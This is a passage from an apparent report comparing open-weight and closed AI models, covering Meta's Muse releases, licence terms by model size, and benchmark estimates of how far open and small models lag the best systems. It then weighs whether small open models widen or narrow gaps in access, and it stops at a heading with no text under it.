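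API-only models are not always larger than open ones. Alibaba describes Qwen3.5-Plus as the hosted version of the open 397B model, with a longer context and built-in tools, so its customers pay for a service around weights that anyone can download. A closed model's lead can also be short. When Qwen3.8-27B, an open model for a single graphics card, came out in August, it outperformed the API-only Qwen3.7-Plus at coding.

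### What Meta promised and what it delivered

Meta became known among developers for its open Llama models, but it kept the weights of Muse Spark closed when it launched the model in April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first model without open weights. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier. Meta stopped publishing the weights of its flagship when it had one that could compete with the leading closed models. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said at the time that the company had "plans to open-source future versions".

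On 10 August, Meta released the first open model in the new line, Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that it can run on a single graphics card and that Meta trained it on Muse Spark's outputs. On the same day, Meta said it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes as the company's most advanced model on the market.

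Three weeks later, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that model too (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and can run on two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each. The announcement gives no version number, but PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as the one whose weights Meta promised in August.

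The open version differs slightly from the one Meta had been selling. Meta gave it extra safety training because people who download it can run it without a hosted model's filters. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, notes that some observers suspected this training had broken the model, since it scored below Muse Spark 1.3. He thinks the open version is Muse Spark 1.2, and that the extra safety training lowered its Intelligence Index score by one point.

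Meta therefore kept its promise in a little over nine weeks. The model was Meta's best public one when it made the promise, but by October it had three newer ones: Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. It had introduced the two Wonder models, both closed, only days before. Anyone who planned around the August announcement got the promised model after it had stopped being Meta's most advanced.

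### Developers that open their largest models

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, 284B and 1.6T parameters, both under the MIT licence. *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景* (李, 2026), an article on Chinese AI companies' business models, explains that free weights build trust by letting developers check the model's performance for themselves, and that companies without the machines to run it pay for DeepSeek's API. 李 thinks the approach wins many users but earns relatively little from them.

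Moonshot sells its flagship for a short time before giving it away. It launched Kimi K3 in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on its API on 23 October, with a promise of weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day. This was a much stronger model, relative to its closed competitors, than anything Google, OpenAI or Meta has opened. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives its launch score on the Intelligence Index as 55. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had 53 at the time, and only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, with 58. (Artificial Analysis seems to have made the index harder since the spring, so Muse Spark's 52 is not comparable.)

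Amazon also released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, which has 1.1 trillion parameters according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon had little to lose by opening it, because the company had gone a year without a new Nova model and earns money when customers run Ergo on its cloud.

Amazon also keeps a speed advantage that the weights do not include. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo runs at more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's cloud, with a mode that runs at 2,200 tokens per second in limited preview. Those speeds depend on Amazon's own chips and software, so a company that runs Ergo elsewhere would have to measure its speed itself.

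### Why developers hold back their best models

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang has given security and performance as Meta's reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology. Wang did not mention money, but The Decoder wrote that Meta has spent enormous sums on computing and staff, and that this spending must eventually pay off.

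The commercial problem with open weights is that the developer loses control of the price. Meta decides who can sell Muse Wonder, which is closed, but seven API services offered Muse Spark Open on the day it came out. Any of them can undercut the others, and none has to recover the cost of training.

Supporters of open models can point to Moonshot, which sells plenty of API access despite publishing its weights. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million in March 2026 to more than $300 million in mid-June, 李 reports, and the API brings in over 70% of the company's income. A developer can therefore open its flagship and still find paying customers, though Moonshot might have earned more with closed weights. The company tightened its licence a month later.

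Constellation Research argues that Meta can afford to give models away because it makes its money from advertising. If so, Meta has less need than Anthropic or OpenAI to keep models closed, and revenue alone is a weaker explanation for its decision to keep Muse Wonder closed.

The safety argument for keeping weights closed is that nobody can recall them once they are published, whereas a company that hosts its own model can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and fix weaknesses it discovers later. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more tests, explaining that it could not recall the weights after release.

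Holding back one model may achieve little if a competitor publishes a similar one. Moonshot tried a middle course with K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of the new generation's gain. People worried about misuse could see this as a reason to keep such models closed, but others could argue that the ability is now public anyway, so defenders might as well have good open models too. Kitson reports that Zuckerberg has suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's treatment of Muse Wonder.

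Safety also doesn't explain why developers keep old models closed. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo, an open model, completed 65.4% of the tasks in an internal software engineering test, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5 and 40.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, both closed models of the previous generation. The test is Amazon's own and measures coding ability rather than danger. Still, if misuse were the main concern, the case for withholding a model should weaken once people can download a better one.

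Competition is a more likely reason for keeping old models closed. Weights reveal a model's design, and a rival can build its own product on them. An API reveals less, but a rival can still imitate the model by training on its answers.

### How the terms change with size

Developers that open both small and large models often attach more conditions to the large ones.

| Model | Size | Licence | Main conditions |
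|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, five of seven sizes | 0.5B–32B | Apache 2.0 | keep the notices |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3B | research licence | no commercial use |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | Qwen licence | Alibaba's permission needed above 100 million monthly users |
| Muse Glimmer | 30B | Apache 2.0 | keep the notices |
| Muse Spark Open | 816B | Muse Model License | label on products, use policy, separate licence above a revenue threshold |
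| Ergo | 1.1T | Amazon's own | use policy, separate agreement for larger hosting companies |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | Moonshot's own | commercial licence for large-scale use |

Meta's licence for Muse Glimmer is looser than its licence for Muse Spark Open. A company can build Muse Glimmer into a product without asking permission. According to Lambert, a product that uses Muse Spark Open must carry the words "Built with Muse" and comply with Meta's acceptable use policy. He puts the licence's revenue threshold at $20 million a month across the whole business, though accounts of the figure conflict. The licence allows internal research and internal applications.

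The conditions also cover adapted versions of the model and the text it produces. Lambert thinks this makes it unclear whether developers can legally use that text to train other models. The clause is surprising from Meta, because Zuckerberg defended distillation in his August essay on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

Amazon's $20 million threshold is measured over any 12 months, not per month, and applies only to businesses that offer Ergo to others as a model service. A hosting start-up with $30 million in annual revenue would need an agreement with Amazon but, on Lambert's figure, no separate licence from Meta. A retailer with $600 million in annual revenue that puts the model in a shopping assistant would need a licence from Meta but no agreement with Amazon.

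Moonshot's terms have become stricter as its models have improved. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reports that large-scale users of K3 need a commercial licence. A month after K3's release, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over a share of the revenue from hosting it, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *China's Moonshot In Talks With Microsoft, Amazon, Google Over K3 Revenue Sharing* (2026). TMTPost's *免费的代价* describes the same trend at Z.ai and MiniMax and concludes that open licences are becoming a way to charge.

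Charging for a large model is also more practical than charging for a small one. Few companies host trillion-parameter models, so a developer can find and bill them. Collecting fees from everyone who runs a 2B model on a phone would be almost impossible.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 doesn't fit this pattern, because its strictest licence was on the 3B model. Mistral did something similar in October 2024, when it let researchers use the weights of Ministral 8B but offered the 3B version only commercially. Three billion parameters is a convenient size for phones, and both companies may have hoped to sell those models to phone makers. Alibaba later released all eight sizes of Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Meta used one licence for every size of Llama 3.1, from 8B to 405B. Under that licence, companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to request separate permission.

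It is unclear how much these conditions matter in practice. Lambert says almost nobody complied with earlier rules about displaying a model's name, and he expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He also observes that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt. A bank's lawyers may be less willing than a start-up to risk breaching a licence, so a slightly weaker model under Apache 2.0 might suit the bank better.

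### What users lose when only the smaller sizes are open

A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company cannot process them with a closed flagship like Gemini 4, however cheap the API is. It can run Gemma 4 31B on its own machine instead. If it can afford the servers, it can also run Ergo or Kimi K3.1 Pro in the building, and so use a developer's best model without sending the records out.

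Other users can reach the flagship through the API, but on the developer's terms. The developer can change or withdraw the model, or raise its price, and a company that has spent months testing one version may have to start again. Downloaded weights stay the same for as long as someone keeps the file. API customers can adapt the model only as far as the service permits, and researchers cannot examine its weights to study how it works.

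Someone with an ordinary laptop could not run an 816B model, so keeping it closed affects them less directly. Open flagships still help such users because competition among hosting companies keeps prices down and outsiders can make smaller versions that the developer never released. With only an API, outsiders cannot prune the model and usually have to distil from the text it returns, often under terms that forbid using that text to build a competing model.

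## How far smaller open models fall behind the best systems

The best open-weight model may be weaker than the best closed one, and the best model that users can run on their own hardware may be weaker still. Most published estimates cover only the gap between open and closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers both gaps, using the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. On 1 September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader, the best model for a single server was ten points behind, and the best for a single GPU was 23 points behind. For someone with one GPU, hardware therefore accounted for 20 of the 23 points.

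Mozilla campaigns for open models, and *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that Mozilla's chief technology officer reportedly described the report as partly advocacy. However, the scores come from Artificial Analysis, and a 23-point gap does little to support Mozilla's case.

### The best open model against the best closed one

Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. Epoch compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For each day, it took the best open model so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

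This test is generous to open models. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. On scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind, but the margins of error are several points wide and the two models' ranges mostly overlap.

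Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The gap therefore sounds smaller when described as four months than when compared to those two models, partly because the generous test shortens the lag without changing the points. Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and 7 points.

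Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag for individual models, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. For each model, Raschka took the day the weights became public and looked back to the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
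| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, because it increased by a day for every day that nobody released a better open model. The lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot had sold access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, and counting from then would give a lag of 52 days instead of 64.

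The table shows no steady decline in the lag, which is a problem for forecasts that open models will soon catch up. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking post from an AI infrastructure company, drew a trend line through earlier lags that reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days, although on a different index.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes a more careful case that the gap is closing. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). For each era, they measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 took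 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are very few to base a trend on, and the result depends on which closed model counts as the start of an era. A fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to half, while a fall to six is less than a third. The method also measures how long open models take to match a particular closed model, which its developer may have replaced by then. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 four days before Kimi K2.6 came out.

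Lags on specific skills are often longer. Britain's AI Security Institute published its first analysis of the gap in cyber abilities in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's publications, gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

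### How benchmark tuning hides part of the gap

A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without making it equally better at other work. Cloutier and colleagues explain that developers do this by building training environments that closely mimic the benchmark. Preparing a model for a private test is harder because the developer cannot see the questions.

In spring 2026, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind closed models on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. Such a lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing it, usually measured in steps of five percentage points. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for public ones. Its four-month estimate may therefore be too short.

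Some of the difference may come from hosting rather than tuning. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often use another hosting company instead of a Chinese developer's own API. Some hosts run open models with subtle faults that lower the models' scores.

Differences between tests of practical work are also large. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of work at a computer's command line, while OpenAI's Sol scored 88.8. But on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional knowledge work, K3 was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and the standard formula converts them into an expected win rate:

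win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A 92-point lead means that Fable 5's work should win about 63% of the comparisons. K3 also scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for everyday work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, so the preference doesn't only reflect a difference in ability.

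These estimates cover only models that the public can use. A closed developer may have had a better model for months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after it finished training the model. Open developers also take time to release their models, but the lag between public releases can be much shorter than the lag between the models developers have internally.

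### What a lag of four months means

A lag in months does not show how much less a model can do. Mozilla tried to convert the lag into a difference in capability using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model takes.

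Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind on this measure. If a closed model's time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the conversion is:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If time horizons double every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month lag corresponds to a 1.74-fold difference in horizon (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). Mozilla gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, so a typical leading open model of the same date would have one of about seven hours. By METR's definition, Opus 4.6 would fail half of all 12-hour tasks and complete some longer ones, so Mozilla goes too far in concluding that both models can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over 12.

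The ratio stays at 1.74 only if open and closed models improve at the same rate. Mozilla gives doubling times of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones. The ratio of 1.74 fits that order, because it is the closed models' speed that determines how far they get during the lag. The future of the gap depends heavily on which group is faster:

| Closed models double every | Open models double every | Ratio now | Ratio after a year |
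|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 5.5 months | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 5.5 months | 3.9 months | 1.74 | 0.94 |
| 3.9 months | 5.5 months | 1.74 | 3.2 |

At the rates Mozilla gives, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then take the lead. If the rates were swapped, the ratio would grow by a factor of 1.9 in a year. Even in the first row, where the lag and the ratio stay the same, horizons of 12 and seven hours would become about 54 and 31 hours, so the difference would grow from five hours to 23. People can therefore describe the same gap as stable or widening, depending on the measure.

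The data are too uncertain to show which of these futures is more likely. METR (2026) reports that the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate, so the uncertainty about one model is larger than the supposed ratio between open and closed models. METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

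An open model can match an older system within months and still score far below the newest one if progress has been fast in between. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then, Claude Fable 5 was nine points higher on the Intelligence Index.

### The best model that fits on one graphics card

The most direct estimate of the hardware gap is more than a year old. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for one top gaming card matched the best models of any kind from six to 12 months earlier. Epoch compared trend lines for the two groups on four measures:

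| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between two answers) | 12.4 months |

The longest lag was on LM Arena, the only one of the four measures based on what users prefer. Epoch warns that small open models are more likely to be optimised for specific benchmarks, so most of its figures may understate the lag on real work. But the LM Arena gap was also closing, with scores rising by about 125 points a year for small open models and about 80 for the best models.

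The estimate depends on which models count as fitting on a graphics card. Epoch set the limit for Nvidia's 32 GB RTX 5090 at 40 billion parameters, assuming 4-bit weights and a context of 8,000 tokens. The weights would take about 20 GiB (a slightly larger unit than the gigabyte), the cache 6.6 GiB and other software about 2 GiB. Together they would almost fill the card's 29.8 GiB of memory.

But reasoning models often write long answers. Epoch calculates that a 20,000-token answer would need a cache of about 15 GiB, which would lower the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters. The limit would fall less for designs that need a smaller cache, like Qwen3.5's. The scores probably come mostly from models running at higher precision, so the estimate leaves out the small loss from 4-bit weights.

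Epoch's publications list has no newer estimate for gaming cards, but its ECI data allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind by scores alone. That is near the upper end of Epoch's earlier range.

Qwen3.5's 397B flagship scored 146.1, only 1.2 points more than the 35B model, although it has 11 times as many parameters. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 the same month. On this index, Qwen3.5 users lost far more from using an open model than from using a small one, whereas Mozilla's figures suggest that using a small model loses more.

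Some of the contradiction comes from the choice of models. The best open model in Mozilla's data was Kimi K3, which came out later and is much stronger than the Qwen3.5 flagship. The margin of error in ECI scores is also larger than 1.2 points, so the two Qwen models could easily be further apart. Benchmarks matter too, because the gap between sizes is small on some tests and very large on others.

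In the talk that AI Engineer summarised, Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 gaming card would be able to run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Even if he is right, the lag would be longer than Epoch found. GLM-5.2 was already 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, so the card would be able to run a model as good as GPT-5.4 nearly two years after GPT-5.4's release.

### What small models lose most

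Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 (2026) shows how much the performance loss varies within a family. The two larger models fit on one high-end gaming GPU when quantized to 4 bits, while Google designed the smaller E4B and E2B for phones and laptops.

| Test | 31B | 26B (4B active) | E4B | E2B | Share of the 31B's score kept by E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU (exam questions in 14 languages) | 88.4 | 86.3 | 76.6 | 67.4 | 76% |
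| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 82.3 | 58.6 | 43.4 | 51% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 89.2 | 88.3 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 42% |
| τ²-bench (customer-service tasks with tools) | 76.9 | 68.2 | 42.2 | 24.5 | 32% |
| MRCR v2 (finding passages in 128,000 tokens) | 66.4 | 44.1 | 25.4 | 19.1 | 29% |

The losses are greatest on long documents and tasks with many steps. The last column slightly understates the losses on MMMLU and GPQA, because a model that guesses at random would get about 25% on them. The 26B model nearly matches the 31B at mathematics but scores a third lower on long documents, so a buyer who looked only at mathematics scores would think the two were interchangeable.

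Knowledge of obscure facts also drops quickly as models get smaller, as the Ministral family's trivia scores showed. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025) reports that the 120B model correctly answered 16.8% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, while the 20B model correctly answered 6.7%. The 20B model rarely declined to answer and got 91% of the questions wrong. On the AIME 2025 math competition, both models scored about 98% with tools.

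Specialised knowledge can be easier than trivia, at least for mid-sized and large models. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, Ermilov (2026) tested 72 models on 505 questions based on textbooks and course material. The best open model, GLM-4.7, got 98.6% right, compared with 99.8% for the best closed model, and several cheaper open models passed 90%. Llama 3.2 3B came last with 57.6%. Someone who knew no geology could have scored 43% by always choosing the longest of the four options. However, Llama 3.2 3B was more than a year old, and a newer 3B model might do better.

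Small differences in reliability add up over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 50-step task 61% of the time. At 97% per step, those figures fall to 74% and 22%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but a small model may be worse at that too.

The gap between the 20B and 120B gpt-oss models varies by test. On the retail part of τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test, the 20B scored 54.8% and the 120B scored 67.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing real software bugs, they scored 60.7% and 62.4%. Developers know SWE-bench well, so tuning for it may hide part of the difference, but the result also suggests that a small model can do well on the kinds of long tasks it was trained on.

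Qwen3's 4B model falls further behind the 235B flagship on long documents. The Qwen Team tested both on RULER, a benchmark that measures how well models find and combine information in texts of different lengths. With 4,000 tokens, the 4B model scored 95.1% and the flagship 97.7%. With 128,000 tokens, they scored 66.0% and 90.6%. The smaller model can therefore accept a long report but not use it reliably, which makes its advertised context length a poor guide for buyers.

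Even very large open models can fall far behind the best closed ones. Mozilla compared two very large models on a test that requires finding several pieces of information in a million tokens of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, scored 89%, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 41%. Someone who wants to search very long texts may therefore need a closed model, even if they have the hardware to run a large open one.

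Small models fall further behind large ones in languages with less training text. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 reports scores on the MMLU exam and translations of it. The 8B model scored 18 points below the 405B model in English, 23 in Spanish, 28 in Thai and 29 in Hindi. The gap may be wider still for languages with less text online than Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. These models are from 2024, and newer small models have improved, but Gemma 4's average across 14 languages could hide the same pattern because it does not show the scores for the weakest languages.

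### How much search, reasoning and fine-tuning help

Users can make up for some of these losses without buying a larger machine. A search tool can supply missing facts, as Gemma 4's results on Humanity's Last Exam showed. Tools also raised gpt-oss-20b's score on that exam from 10.9% to 17.3% and gpt-oss-120b's from 14.9% to 19.0%, narrowing the gap between them from four points to less than two.

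Search helps less when the answer is spread over many pages, because the model has to read and combine them, and small models are especially weak at this. Search also requires an internet connection or a local collection of documents. A clinic could give a small model the relevant page of its own treatment guidelines, but a person asking about any topic would depend on the search engine to find the right page.

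Extra reasoning time helps most with mathematics and logic. The Qwen Team tested every Qwen3 model with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers:

| | AIME 2024, direct answer | AIME 2024, with thinking | RULER at 128,000 tokens, direct answer | RULER at 128,000 tokens, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25.0 | 73.8 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 72.0 |
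| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 40.1 | 85.7 | 90.6 | 86.0 |

In mathematics, the 4B model with thinking easily beat the flagship without it. The flagship led by 12 points when both models used thinking, compared with 15 points when neither did. On long documents, thinking barely helped the 4B model and made the other two models worse. The Qwen Team suggested that the reasoning might interfere with finding information in the text. Thinking also cannot supply a missing fact unless the model can work it out from something it knows.

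Reasoning also takes time, particularly on ordinary hardware. A 20,000-token answer would take less than two minutes at the 194 tokens per second that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached on an RTX 5090. A MacBook running the dense 27B model at 20 tokens per second would need about 17 minutes.

Fine-tuning can put small open models ahead of leading closed models on narrow tasks. In *LoRA Land* (2024), Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned ten open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, on 31 tasks such as classifying text or extracting information from it. The fine-tuned versions scored on average 34 points higher than the originals and 10 points higher than GPT-4, then one of the best closed models. GPT-4 was not fine-tuned for these tasks, and it still did better on broad tests such as MMLU and general programming.

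A company that wants to sort customer complaints into 20 categories could do very well with an 8B model fine-tuned on good examples, if the categories rarely change. Fine-tuning is less promising for a general assistant, since nobody can collect examples of everything its users will ask. It also adds few facts to the model beyond those in the training data.

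## Whether smaller open models narrow or widen gaps in access

Small open models can give people AI tools they never had and, at the same time, leave most people with a weak model while a few companies use the best ones. A farmer who gets a first AI tool is better off than before, even if a laboratory elsewhere has moved further ahead. Whether the gap narrows therefore depends on which people one compares and how one defines access.

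### What "democratising AI" can mean

AI companies often describe their releases as democratising AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four aims that people mean by the phrase. The last column of this table applies those categories to model families, and the judgements in it are this report's, not the paper's.

| Aim | Meaning | What a small open model can add |
|---|---|---|
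| Use | more people can use AI tools | it runs on machines that people already own |
| Development | more people can build, adapt and examine AI | it is cheap to fine-tune and study |
| Profits | more people share the money that AI earns | other companies can sell services based on it |
| Governance | the people affected influence decisions about AI | very little, because the developer decides what to release |

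Seger and colleagues list smaller versions of models as one way to let more people take part in AI development. Their example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose maker advertised that it could run on consumer graphics cards.

The aims can conflict. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using an AI tool that designs drugs, and someone could use it to design poisons. If the public decided through a fair process to restrict the tool, democratic governance would limit democratic use, although everyone could still benefit from the medicines. Seger and colleagues think governance should take precedence in such cases. They suggest that companies say "broad accessibility" when they mean only that anyone can have the product. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that AI cannot be democratised without democratic governance.

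By this standard, most claims about small open models are claims about accessibility. That is still worth having, and it is easier to measure.

### Why people may be unable to use weights they can download

Publishing a model does not guarantee that people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides the obstacles into resourcing (hardware, electricity and staff), technical usability (whether there is software a non-specialist can operate) and utility (whether the model does what users need, such as working in their language).

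Their figures for Llama 3.1 405B show how large the first obstacle can be. At 8 bits per parameter, the model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $25,000 each in early 2025. At 16 bits and with its full context, it needs 12, which cost $300,000. DeepSeek-V3 needs eight of the larger H200s, which cost $256,000 in total. These sums exclude the servers that house the chips. Quantizing Llama to 4 bits would roughly halve the number of chips, but they would still cost far more than a household or a small school could afford.

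GPT-4 was a closed model, but anyone with a browser could type a question into it, so for most people it was more accessible than Llama 3.1 405B. Llama was more accessible to researchers who wanted to examine the weights, because Meta had released them.

Smaller sizes mainly solve the hardware problem. Solaiman and colleagues mention an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that runs on a personal computer. The user still has to choose a model, a file format and a program to run it, although free programs have made this much easier. A small model can also make the third obstacle worse, because it performs less well than a larger one.

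### The case that small open models narrow the gap

Someone who has downloaded a small model can use it without an internet connection, an account or a credit card. Their questions stay on their own machine, and each one costs only the electricity to run it. No company can refuse to serve their country. They can also fine-tune the model without permission, including for a trade or dialect too small to interest the developer.

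Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives examples in the introduction to Mozilla's report. East African farmers use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava plants from pictures of the leaves, even without a signal. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

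These cases support the idea that people benefit from AI they control, but they are weaker evidence for small members of model families, because the first two are specialised tools for images and speech and the Swiss consortium trained its own model. Krikorian gives no figures for how many people use the tools or how well they work. The Māori project also complicates the link between openness and control. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them, so those communities gain influence by restricting what outsiders can do.

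In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August 2026, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that the safest way to introduce superintelligence (AI more capable than people) is to distribute it so widely that nobody can dominate anyone else. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business, and concludes that restricting open models would be a mistake.

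The lawyer example works only if the lawyers are about equally good. A tenant with a 4B model would be better prepared than a tenant without one, but might still lose to a landlord with the best closed model. A cassava farmer has no such opponent, so the diagnosis is just as useful whatever anyone else's model can do. Small models therefore help most with tasks that are not contests, such as translating a letter, learning algebra or sorting a clinic's records. Zuckerberg's argument is about contests, where a weaker model may be of little help.

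### The case that they widen it

Free weights are most useful to people who already have the hardware to run them, such as the server that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs. Large companies can also get more from the smaller models, because they have staff to fine-tune and test them. If a developer released only a flagship model, nearly all the direct benefit would go to well-equipped organisations.

But this is an objection to releasing only large models. Adding a 4B version gives a model to people who would otherwise have none, without taking anything away from them. Google would presumably sell Gemini whether or not it gave Gemma away. A small model can widen the gap only if its existence changes what somebody else does.

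Smaller open models could widen gaps in access in several ways. A university might refuse to pay for a better model because a free one is available. A government might decide that it had solved the problem of access. A developer might face less pressure to release its flagship model's weights once it had released a smaller model. The first possibility already worries some scientists. The others are plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe what Google would do with Gemini if Gemma did not exist.

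A harder objection to answer is that the developer still decides which models exist. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a 2025 letter, Meta said it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In the 2026 essay, it promised to resume releasing "some open source models". Both statements leave the choice to Meta. Users can adapt the models they receive, but they cannot make the company release a size it has decided to sell.

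### Hosted access to large open models

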